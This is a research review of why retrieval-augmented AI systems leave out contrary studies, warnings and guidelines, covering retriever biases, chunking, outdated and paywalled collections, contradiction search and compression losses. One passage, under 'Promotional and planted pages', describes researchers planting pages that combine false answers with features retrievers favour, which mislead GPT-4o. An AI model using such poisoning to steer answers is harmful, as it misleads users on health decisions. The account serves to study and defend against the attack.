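Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. Neither helped consistently alone, but together they raised Llama's accuracy above its no-retrieval score by up to 12 percentage points on one medical exam benchmark, MedMCQA, and 8.2 points on a harder one, MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same tests, but did not improve on three others where its scores were already high. A model can choose the right option in an exam without giving a complete explanation, so these gains are only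 indirect evidence that the remedies would reduce omissions.

### When every needed paper is in the collection

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (July 2026) ruled out the collection as a cause of missing evidence. The study turned 63 machine learning papers into tasks, using each paper's title and abstract as the research question and the papers it cited, 17.7 on average, as the evidence set. Every cited paper in the evidence sets was in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. A 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, wrote a cited brief for each question.

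Chaganti varied how much of each source the model received. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58, but citation recall, the share of the needed papers that the brief cited, stayed near 0.40. The retriever found 43.2% of the needed papers, and the model cited about 92% of those. The model could cite only what the retriever returned, so citation recall is the product of these two rates, 0.432 × 0.92 ≈ 0.40.

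Chaganti combines the two qualities in "trustworthy coverage", which is faithfulness multiplied by citation recall. It rose from 0.18 to 0.22 as the model saw more of each source. A brief scores low if it supports its claims well but cites few of the needed papers. Because the measure multiplies a share of claims by a share of papers, 0.22 is not a share of either. A reader also needs the two factors to know what went wrong.

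Chaganti concludes that retrieval limits coverage. That is correct for the system as it stood, since 57% of the needed papers were lost in the search and only about 3% in the writing. But when the model received all the needed papers directly, it cited only 60% of them. If utilization had stayed at 92%, citation recall would have risen to 0.92. The identity therefore shows where one run lost its evidence but can't predict the effect of fixing the retriever.

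Repairing a finished draft did not recover the missing papers either. In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti tried deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them and attaching different citations. Faithfulness rose from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69, but citation recall fell from 0.385 to between 0.27 and 0.30, meaning that the repaired briefs cited fewer of the needed papers. A developer who looked only at faithfulness would have seen a clear improvement and missed this loss. Chaganti says that no repair improved trustworthy coverage, although the reported figures rise slightly, from 0.168 to between 0.184 and 0.197.

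These results come from a single small model. A reference list is also a rough guide to what a brief must contain, because authors cite some papers out of habit, and a good brief could leave those out.

### What error taxonomies count

Other researchers start from wrong answers and assign each a cause. Leung and colleagues sorted errors into 16 types across four stages. Their classifier attributed 30% of the 832 wrong answers to chunking, 31% to retrieval, 7% to reranking and 33% to generation, so about two thirds went wrong before generation. The classifier matched the human annotators' choice of stage in only 57.8% of cases. The annotators chose retrieval more often and generation less often, so the early stages may account for even more of the errors. Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the document collection.

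They then split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator. The number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, almost entirely because there were fewer errors in the early stages. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, which raised their share of wrong answers from 33% to 54%. The classifier labelled 26 answers incomplete, up from 17. As in Chaganti's study, passing more evidence to the generator gave it more to leave out or misread.

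*Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, applied a similar taxonomy to questions about Dutch guidelines for family doctors. An LLM judge recorded a missed retrieval when the retrieved passages contained less than 80% of the claims in the reference answer, and an incomplete answer when the system used less than 80% of the claims it had retrieved. Of the questions describing a patient's case, 31% had a missed retrieval and 13% an incomplete answer, compared with 10% and 7% of direct factual questions. Apawti suggests that a likely reason for the difference is that patients' cases describe symptoms, whereas the guidelines are organised around diagnoses and treatments. Nobody checked the judge's labels on a large scale, so the exact rates are uncertain.

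Apawti allowed several labels per answer, which matters because an answer can lose facts at more than one stage. Of the 26 incomplete answers about patients' cases, 14 also had a missed retrieval. Leung and colleagues assigned each wrong answer to one stage, so their method could not record that the migraine answer lost two facts in retrieval and two in writing. Both taxonomies depend on a complete reference answer.

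### Agents that search repeatedly

Repeated searching ought to reduce retrieval losses. Liu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* by running six agents with the same retriever on BrowseComp-Plus. This benchmark has 830 difficult questions, a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human labels for the "gold" documents that contain enough information to answer the question.

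For five of the six agents, most wrong answers (52% to 64%) came from runs that never retrieved a gold document. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%. These figures understate the retrieval losses, because Liu and Zhu counted a wrong answer as a utilization failure whenever the agent had found at least one gold document, even if it had missed others. On average, the best agent retrieved 79% of the gold documents and the weakest 52%. All the agents used the same retriever, so Liu and Zhu attribute that gap to the queries the models wrote.

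Longer searches seldom helped. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the search steps added no new evidence, and unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. On questions where only some agents found a gold document, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Agents could almost never answer these questions from memory when retrieval failed.

Tests give mixed results on whether repeated searching finds more of the relevant literature. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents that searched over several rounds found 27% to 31% of the relevant papers in their top 100 results, compared with about 21% for the best single searches. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked systems to find earlier papers that had inspired, or could have inspired, a research project. An agent found 42% of these papers in its top 20 results, whereas one search with the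 strongest retriever found 48%. An agent using Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, even though the model may have seen the finished projects in training. The test covered inspiring papers rather than contrary trials or warnings, but it shows why repeated searching can fail. The useful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the researchers had rejected, and every new query went through a retriever that ranks by similarity.

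*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that, on one question, put a missing date back into its fourth query and found a passage that a single search had missed. On another question, the agent stopped after two searches, wrongly added three sums of money together, and scored lower than the single-search system.

Agents add more places where evidence can be lost. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, traced passages through a search tool that retrieves pages and then selects extracts to show the agent. The tool had 42.7% of the supporting passages among its candidates but never showed them to the agent. When the tool had shown no supporting passage, replacing one extract with a supporting passage from the same page raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points. In an example from *Search, Inspect,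 Fetch* (2026), the search results listed three of the four pages that held the answer, and the agent opened none of them. An evaluator who counts such pages as retrieved will blame the writing stage for omitting evidence the model never read. Retrieval recall should therefore count only the text that reached the generator.

### When writing loses more

Some researchers believe that the main weakness has moved to utilization. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) supports this view with an experiment that placed the needed evidence in the model's context, surrounded by distracting text. Accuracy fell as the amount of distracting text grew. This is good evidence that distracting text lowers utilization. But since the experiment guaranteed perfect retrieval, it can't show which stage loses more evidence in ordinary use.

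Stronger evidence comes from long reports, which require a model to carry over many facts. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compares what seven recent models retrieved with what they wrote in 24 cases. Qwen3.8 Max kept the largest share of the knowledge it had retrieved, 65.6%. Its average scores for breadth and depth fell by only about 10% and 8% between retrieval and report, so a summary score can drop only slightly even when about a third of the retrieved items are missing from the report.

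When the evidence is easy to find, more failures can instead occur after retrieval than during it. *MemTrace* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from stored memories. In a sample of 300 probes, a simple retriever missed the evidence in only 7%. In another 73%, it found the evidence but the system still failed. The probes were deliberately hard, so the failure rate is not typical, but the retriever clearly wasn't the main problem.

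The same kind of agent can also fail at different stages on different tests. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find web answers, failed because the agent never found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the figure was about 6%, and more of the failures occurred when the agent put its answer together. Questions about rare side effects may be more like those in BrowseComp, and questions about a well-known guideline more like those in GAIA, so a developer can't assume that either result applies to a new system.

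Jonah and colleagues looked for the problem more directly, by applying the same remedy at two stages. They built a graph of the people, things and relationships mentioned in their documents. When they used it to fetch up to two extra passages for HotpotQA questions that require linking two Wikipedia articles, the share of questions with complete evidence rose from 22% to 46%, and average accuracy across four models rose by 17 percentage points. When they added facts from the graph to the prompt instead of extra passages, accuracy rose by 2 points. On a second set of questions, 86% of which already had complete evidence, the extra passages raised accuracy by 1 point. Each set had only 50 questions, but all four models improved on the first set with the extra passages.

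## Why do retrievers miss contrary studies, warnings and guidelines?

Supporting passages usually far outnumber contrary studies, warnings and guidelines, and the generator's prompt includes only a few passages, so even a retriever that chose at random would often miss the contrary evidence. Real retrievers also have biases that can make this more likely, such as favoring passages that repeat the question's wording or name an answer the underlying model already rates as likely. Some evidence can't be retrieved because it is behind a paywall or newer than the collection.

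### Thirty passages against two

Suppose a collection holds 32 passages on whether a drug works. Thirty report that it does and two report that it doesn't. If a retriever picks k of them at random, with no preference for either side, the chance that it misses both contrary passages is:

P(miss both) = (32 − k)(31 − k) / (32 × 31)

With k = 5, this chance is 702/992, or 71%. With k = 16, the number of passages in Kim and colleagues' medical study, it is 24%. The retriever would have to return 25 of the 32 passages to bring it below 5%.

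A modest bias against contrary passages makes a large difference. If a contrary passage is half as likely as a supporting one to be drawn each time, the chance of missing both contrary passages rises to 84% when five passages are retrieved and 48% when sixteen are. Even a retriever that was twice as likely to draw a contrary passage would miss both in 51% of five-passage searches.

Counting passages is a poor way to weigh evidence. A small trial may appear in its own abstract, two reviews and a dozen news stories, while a much larger trial that found no effect appears once. Five favourable passages may therefore misrepresent the evidence even if they are a fair sample of a literature that is 94% favourable.

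Most RAG systems retrieve the same number of results, k, for every question. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cutoff that adapts to each question. The scores of ranked results typically fall steeply, flatten out and then fall steeply again. The method locates the bend in this curve and uses a statistical test to find the nearby point after which the scores look like noise. On three question-answering benchmarks, its F1 came within 2% to 3% of the F1 achieved with the best possible cutoff.

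This would retrieve a contrary passage that ranked sixth with a high score, but not one that the retriever scored low, because the method relies on higher scores meaning a higher chance of relevance. The test also counted a passage as relevant only if it contained the exact text of the expected answer, so a passage that gave only a different answer counted as irrelevant.

### Preference for the expected answer

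Developers build dense retrievers from language models, which have already learned many facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether those facts influence how retrievers rank passages. For example, if someone asks for the most popular programming language, the retriever might favour passages that mention the answer its model has learned, even if they don't discuss popularity.

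The team started from simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as George Washington, "sibling of" and a sibling's name. For each fact, they wrote two one-sentence passages that were identical except for the object. One named the recorded answer and the other an alternative of the same type. They also measured how strongly the model favoured the recorded answer before it saw either passage:

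x = log p(recorded answer | prompt) − log p(alternative | prompt)

They kept the cases in which x was positive and drew 1,000 of them for each of eight retrievers. In all eight, a larger x went with a larger score advantage for the passage that named the recorded answer, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR, an older retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Squared, these correlations mean that the model's expectation accounts for only about 4% to 27% of the variation in the score gap.

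In a harder test, one passage contained the expected answer but described the wrong relation, so it didn't answer the question. The other passage described the right relation with the alternative object. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. On questions with several valid answers, all the retrievers also tended to rank the answer encoded in their model above the others.

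That last result is the most clearly relevant to omissions. Many conditions have several treatments, and a retriever with this bias would tend to return passages about the best-known one. If a guideline has replaced its first-choice drug, the retriever may keep returning passages about the old drug. The bias is less obviously a problem for contrary trials, since the same drug and disease are named whether or not a trial found an effect.

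Avigad and colleagues used template sentences and answers only one token long, so the size of the effect in a real medical collection is unknown. They expect the bias to grow as the underlying models become more knowledgeable. Their evidence for this is mixed, because the 8-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 retriever had a correlation of 0.47, slightly below that of the 4-billion-parameter version.

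### Short, early and literal matches

Some retriever biases don't depend on what the model knows. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one feature, with 250 questions for each comparison. When both documents contained the answer, retrievers gave higher scores to the shorter one, to the one with the answer at the beginning, and to the one that mentioned the subject's name more often. They also preferred spellings that matched the question. For a question about when "Seyhun" was born, a text with that spelling scored higher than the same text with the name "Houshang Seyhoun".

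Warnings are likely to have several of these disadvantages. A drug leaflet usually lists uses before exceptions, and a regulator may use a drug's chemical name where the patient typed the brand name. The team suggests that long documents do worse because the retriever compresses each one into a single vector, so unrelated material dilutes the relevant part.

The effects add up. In one test, eight retrieval models ranked pairs of documents. One document in each pair contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. The other repeated the subject's name but didn't contain the answer. The models ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to trigger several biases at once, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary search fails. Most of the models were also small by current standards,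 although the best score came from ReasonIR-8B, a larger and newer model.

### Passages that agree with the question

The wording of a question can tilt the results toward one side. Chen and Choi (2024) showed this in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* with about 3,200 questions from debate sites and opinion surveys, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. When they replaced the question with a statement of one view, the results shifted toward that view. Even with the original question, retrievers that found only one side usually found the supporting one. Similarly, a patient who asks why a drug works so well will probably get results that favor the drug, because passages that praise it share more of the question's wording.

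Chen and Choi counted a search as successful only if the top five passages covered every perspective on their list, which usually had two. The best combination of retriever and collection succeeded about 40% of the time. They then pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers searching a large snapshot of the web, and found every perspective for 89% of the questions. Most of the missing perspectives were therefore in the collection but ranked too low. The 89% is probably somewhat high, because a language model judged whether each passage expressed a perspective, and a large pool creates many chances for a false match.

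They tried two remedies. One, maximal marginal relevance, chooses passages one at a time and penalises those that resemble earlier choices. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of:

λ × sim(passage, query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any passage already chosen)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight relevance gets relative to variety. Balancing the two raised the success rate from 30.6% to 33.6% for the retriever Contriever on the web snapshot. The other remedy, which had GPT-4 write several possible views and searched for each, raised the rate to 33.7%. Both remedies lowered the rate for some other combinations of retriever and corpus, and the second nearly halved it for DPR on the same snapshot.

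The small gain from the first remedy is unsurprising, because passages with different wording can still agree. A trial that found no effect can also read almost exactly like one that did, and the remedy can then lower its score for the resemblance. These results are from 2024 and are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in current systems.

### The mathematical limit on single vectors

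A retriever might also miss a document because its vectors can't represent the right set of results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that such a limit exists for retrievers that turn each text into one vector. They imagine a collection of n documents in which every possible set of k documents is the correct result for some query. To return a particular set, the query's vector must score higher with those k documents than with all the others, by some margin. Two different sets then need query vectors that lie at least a minimum distance apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many. For vectors of length 1 and a score gap of 2γ, the result is:

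d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With a score gap of 0.2, a million documents and k = 10, the vectors need at least 52 dimensions. With k = 1,000, they need at least 3,296. The largest vectors used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000.

By the same formula, returning every possible set of five passages from 32 needs only six dimensions, so the proof can't explain why a retriever would miss the two contrary passages in the drug example. It also doesn't show that contrary evidence is especially likely to be missed, because Weller and colleagues cannot predict which types of combination a retriever will fail on. It does show that a retriever cannot return some sets of results when the collection is large enough. Very specific requests, such as one for trials that found no benefit in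 patients with kidney disease, are more likely to need sets of documents that a retriever was never trained to return together.

The team also built a test, LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The single-vector retrievers struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them. On a version with only 46 documents, the single-vector retrievers still could not find all the correct documents in their top 20.

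Dimension can't fully explain these failures, because directly optimised vectors solved the 46-document version with 12 dimensions. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that point to other causes, such as failures of learning. It also reports that dense retrievers often perform far worse than the geometry allows, even on realistic benchmarks. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible vectors grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is compatible with the lower bound, which for a fixed k also grows with the logarithm of n.

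LIMIT is a good reason to run BM25 alongside dense retrieval, as many systems already do, rather than replacing it with BM25. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small test with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read all 46 documents at once. A language model used as a reranker can correct the order of the documents it receives, but it can't recover a document that the first search dropped.

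Another option is to store several vectors for each text. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed ranking problems for which single vectors must be exponentially large but sets of vectors can stay fairly small. On a benchmark based on these problems, multi-vector models did better from the start and improved much more with training. But the problems are artificial, and nobody has shown that contrary medical evidence has the same structure.

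### Warnings cut off from the advice they qualify

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a recommendation from its exception before any search takes place. Suppose one paragraph of a guideline recommends drug X for migraine, and the next reads, "Do not prescribe it to patients with reduced kidney function." If the two land in different chunks, the second names neither the drug nor migraine, so it will probably score low, like the typhoon passage that never named the Philippines. The first chunk ranks high and reads like unconditional advice.

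The chance of such a split is easy to estimate. Let each chunk have L words, of which o overlap with the next chunk, and let the advice and its warning together span w words. If they start at a random point in a long document and w is between o and L, the chance that at least one chunk contains them both is:

(L − w) / (L − o)

When a document is split into 200-word chunks that overlap by 50 words, a 120-word passage containing advice and its warning falls entirely within one chunk 53% of the time. Without the overlap, this happens 40% of the time. An overlap at least as long as the passage would always keep the advice and warning together, but they can be pages apart.

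Larger chunks keep more text together, but each vector then represents more unrelated material, which Fayyaz and colleagues found lowers a document's score. A developer can instead search short chunks and then give the generator the surrounding section. Adding the document's title and section heading to every chunk also helps, because the kidney warning would then include the drug's name. Both methods use up space in the prompt. Adding a neighbour on each side can turn five chunks into fifteen, so a developer with a fixed limit may have to use fewer sources.

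### Paywalled and outdated collections

According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), chatbots typically draw their scientific content from open-access or publicly available articles, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies. If each of the two contrary studies in the drug example independently had a 30% to 50% chance of being open, the chance that neither was available in full would be 25% to 49%.

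Free abstracts partly make up for paywalled full text, since they often report that a trial found no effect. They are less likely to mention a side effect in a small group of patients or the limits of the study. If the contrary trials happen to be in subscription journals, a system restricted to open articles would also give a one-sided view of the literature, even with perfect retrieval.

An outdated collection causes a similar loss. A system whose files were last updated in March can't return a warning issued in June. Adding the warning fixes only part of the problem, because many older pages still give the old advice, and their varied wording may make some of them a closer match to the question. Developers can record publication dates, mark superseded guidelines and remove retracted papers. Favouring recent documents in general is riskier, because it could rank a new press release above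 a large older trial.

### Promotional and planted pages

Open web collections have the opposite problem, because anyone can add to them. A business that sells a treatment has a reason to publish many pages about it, while a health authority may publish one. If 60 promotional pages joined the 32 passages in the drug example, a random choice of five would miss both contrary passages 89% of the time, up from 71%, even if nobody removed or disputed the contrary studies.

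Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes research by Jeremy Snyder and colleagues on the sources chatbots cite about stem cell treatments for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Their 540 queries to six chatbots, set in five cities, produced 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% were to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit businesses selling treatments, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

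Some of the businesses didn't sell stem cells. Clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, accounted for 17.3% of the for-profit links, though no question mentioned it. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. The chatbots linked to these clinics about 200 times and to public institutions about 190 times.

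The share of for-profit links ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama and 28% for Gemini to 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. That suggests developers have considerable control over it, though the study does not show what the systems with fewer such links did differently. A link to a clinic also doesn't prove that the answer repeated the clinic's claims or that the link displaced an independent source. To test for displacement, researchers would have to remove the commercial pages and see which sources replaced them.

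People can also cause this problem deliberately by planting pages. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote pages that combined a false answer with features that retrievers favour. The retrievers ranked these pages above the page with the true answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the true page. When given the planted page, its accuracy was as much as 34% lower than with no document. The experiment compared only two pages at a time, so it doesn't show how often a planted page would rank first in a collection of millions.

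A system can reduce this crowding by limiting how many passages come from one owner, merging pages that repeat the same text, and reserving places for regulators and guideline bodies. Limits per website are weaker than limits per owner, since one business can run many sites. The system can also label each passage with its publisher, so that the answer can identify a clinic as the seller of the treatment. Restricting the search to approved sources is the strictest option, but the list may leave out a small independent group that found a problem first.

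### Searching separately for contradictions

A more direct remedy is to search for contrary evidence on purpose. In 2025 the biomedical track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, introduced a task for this, BioGen Task A. Each system received a medical question, one sentence from an answer and the papers already cited for that sentence. It had to search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and return up to three further papers that supported the sentence and up to three that contradicted it. If it found both, the contradicting papers had priority.

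*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two separate searches, entered by a team at GE HealthCare. The support search uses BM25 to find 100 papers, drops those already cited and reranks the rest with a model trained on 255 million clicks by PubMed users. The contradiction search retrieves 1,000 papers, splits them into sentences and keeps only the sentences that contain one of 23 negative patterns, such as "no evidence of". A language model then reads the remaining sentences and returns the first three it classifies as contradictions.

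Retrievers are not very sensitive to negation. "The drug reduced strokes" and "the drug did not reduce strokes" concern the same topic and share nearly all their words. A dense retriever may give them similar embeddings, and BM25 gives little weight to a word as common as "not".

The team had no labelled examples from the official task, so it developed the system on SciFact, a set of 5,183 abstracts with labels for support and contradiction. It used 124 supported claims and 64 contradicted ones. It scored the system by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. The score is 1 if a correct paper always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct paper is always in second place.

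| System on the SciFact proxy | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense retrieval with 25 negative queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense retrieval with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter (final system) | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the very low score of 0.023 to dense vectors that fail to separate negated findings from positive ones. But that system also ranked its results by a different formula, which the team says probably suppressed real contradictions, so the score doesn't show the effect of the retriever alone. The last two rows are a better comparison. With the filter, dense retrieval did as well on contradictions as BM25, and without it BM25 did badly. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the type of retriever. In an early test,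 checking single sentences instead of whole abstracts also made contradiction detection 4.8 times better.

The official results were far lower. A language model judged all 23 entries, and the GE HealthCare system's F1 for contradictions was 8.57 out of 100, compared with 53.53 for support. That still placed it second among the teams, behind one whose best entry scored 15.67. Human assessors judged eight of the entries and accepted only 5% of the papers the system returned as contradictions. Its recall was 6.67%. The best entry had a precision of 8.33% and a recall of 10%. The team writes that its system was one of only three to find any contradiction that the assessors accepted, but the scores it prints show five. The human scores are all multiples of about 1.67 points, which suggests that the sample was small and that only a few judgments separate the entries.

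The official and proxy scores measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The test conditions also differed greatly. PubMed has about 30 million documents, nearly 6,000 times as many as SciFact, so a search for rare evidence has that many more chances to return something irrelevant. In addition, the proxy's contradiction score came only from claims with a known contradiction.

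Several of the systems that were best at finding support found almost no contradictions, which the team takes as a sign that the two goals conflict. The conflict may be small, though, because one entry from the leading team scored 67.23 for support, within a point of the best result the paper lists, and 14.15 for contradictions.

The negation filter would also discard a sentence such as "patients on the drug died sooner", which contradicts a claim of benefit without using a negative word. The system classifies every paper as either supporting or contradicting a claim, so it has no category for a paper showing that a drug helps most patients and harms a few. It also gives no preference to newer studies.

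At 5% precision, 19 of every 20 papers returned as contradictions would be false positives, so a generator would need to check them before reporting a disagreement. It is still unknown whether this would improve answers. GE HealthCare entered a second task, which required a complete answer with citations, but ran out of time to include the contradiction search. In that entry, 98.8% of sentences had a citation, and no citation contradicted its sentence. The team's conference paper, *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen*, explains that there were no contradictions because the prompt lacked contrary papers. Assessors accepted 24 of the 30 answers, the lowest count among 17 entries. The team attributes this mainly to a formulaic style and partly to the one-sided evidence.

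A contradiction search would also miss some decisive evidence, such as a warning about kidney disease or a guideline that recommends trying an older drug first, because neither contradicts the claim that a drug prevents migraine. A system or an auditor can look for this evidence with separate searches of regulators' notices and current guidelines. These collections are small, so a warning is ranked against far fewer supporting studies. Reserving space for it in the prompt ensures that the generator at least receives it.

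## Why do generators leave out evidence they were given?

In experiments that isolate the writing stage, models lose evidence mainly by condensing and rewording it. This can remove a warning, a condition or a contrary result without making any remaining sentence false. Models can also overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt. This better-known problem was serious in 2023, but it now lowers large models' accuracy on simple factual questions by only a few percentage points. Separately, safety training leads models to withhold some information.

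### Evidence in the middle of a long prompt

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues placed the one document that answered a question among others that did not, and varied its position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 answered most accurately when that document came first or last. The researchers described evidence between those positions as "lost in the middle".

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trace the dip to the tasks a model learns in training. Models trained on tasks that depend on information from far back in a text favoured the beginning of the prompt, while models trained on tasks that depend mostly on recent text favoured the end. Training on both kinds of task together produced the dip. On this account, the model still has access to the material in the middle but has learned to give it less weight.

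Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put GPT-3.5's drop at more than 20 percentage points and ran a similar test on eight newer models. Each prompt contained 20 documents, with the useful one placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps were often larger in other languages, and DeepSeek-V4's reached 6.2 points in Arabic. Most of the models still did somewhat worse in the middle. But with 500 questions per language, GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions, and even a model unaffected by position would show a small gap by chance. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports no dip for simple factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

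Li and colleagues picked the other 19 documents in their prompts at random from the same dataset. A real retriever returns passages that resemble the question, including some that mislead the model. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations using four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they moved a single relevant passage among harmless ones, accuracy varied by up to 5 points. When they used the top five passages from real searches, arranging the passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

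Their explanation is that a favoured position also strengthens misleading passages. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results of dense retrieval included at least one passage that lacked the answer but had a more than 80% chance of leading the model to give an answer anyway. Adding one such passage lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about 6 points, while moving the relevant passage changed it by less than 4 points.

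All of these tests ask for one fact, so the model only has to find it. A patient who asks whether to take a drug needs the model to include facts that the question doesn't mention, and the position of those facts in the input may matter more. *ARC* (2025) examined summaries of long legal cases and found that every model covered key arguments best when they came near the beginning or end of the case, a pattern that the reference summaries did not follow. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models extract the evidence for a summary from long documents, and all the models without extra training took too little from the middle. The order of whole documents can have a similar effect. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever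 dialect group came first. These summarization tests predate the one by Li and colleagues, so the effect on summaries may have shrunk since.

The position of the question also matters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed maths problems at the end or in the middle of long prompts, with 50 problems per condition. In a prompt of about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) filled with other solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Three of four newer models changed by no more than 4 points, and the fourth lost 32. But when the filler consisted of unanswered problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested. Some of that loss may come from confusion about which question to answer. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem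 at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A RAG developer can avoid most of this loss by putting the user's question after the documents.

### How a warning disappears in compression

Suppose the retriever returns this passage about drug X, the invented migraine drug:

> In a 12-week trial of 412 adults under 55, drug X at 50 mg a day reduced migraine from eight days a month to five. The trial excluded people with kidney disease. Some patients with kidney disease later developed heart rhythm problems on the drug, and the regulator advises against giving it to them.

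A generator with instructions to be brief might write:

> In a trial of 412 adults, drug X reduced migraine from eight days a month to five. Some patients later developed heart rhythm problems.

With room for only one sentence, it might write:

> In a trial of 412 adults, drug X reduced migraine from eight days a month to five.

The passage supports every sentence in both shorter versions. The two-sentence version mentions the side effect but not the group at risk, so a patient with kidney disease has no reason to think it applies to them. The one-sentence version omits the warning and keeps the trial result, which most directly answers whether the drug works.

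Some condensing is unavoidable. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 36,000 hospital discharge summaries and the instructions that doctors wrote for the same patients. The summaries averaged 1,437 tokens and the instructions 176, about an eighth as many. A doctor writing such instructions has to leave out most of the record, and the skill is in keeping what the patient must act on.

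A length limit can cause serious omissions even if the model has no bias against warnings. In the drug X example, eight needed facts reached the generator and it used six. If it had dropped two of the eight at random, the chance of losing the regulator's warning, the guideline recommendation or both would have been 13/28 (46%), and the chance of losing both would have been 1/28 (about 4%). A model that regularly loses both is therefore favouring other facts, and with a longer limit it may just include more of those.

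### Guidelines that lost information in rewriting

Models also drop information when asked only to make a text clearer. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) asked GPT-4, a model since superseded, to rewrite 20 British National Health Service guides to injectable medicines more clearly while keeping the same content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the versions section by section for clinically relevant differences.

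At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 sections, a change of meaning in 18 and an addition in 7. Omissions made up more than half of the 55 problems. All three pharmacists agreed on only eight problems, all of them omissions. GPT-4 sometimes dropped the contents of an entire section, such as the one on compatibility with other medicines, and sometimes a single detail about one of several doses. The changes of meaning included "hypotension" becoming "hypertension", and some rewording weakened a safety warning.

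The omissions were not obvious even to specialists looking for them. Between them, the pharmacists found omissions in 30 sections, but each marked only 18 of these on average. Some of the difference may reflect disagreement about what was clinically relevant, but a single reviewer would probably have missed some real omissions.

The team compared the rewritten guides with the originals using BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the words of two texts by their vectors and gives a score from 0 to 1. The scores, between 0.88 and 0.96, gave little sign of trouble. Jones and colleagues cite an average of 0.815 for pairs of professional translations of the same sentence, so by this measure the rewritten guides were unusually close to the originals.

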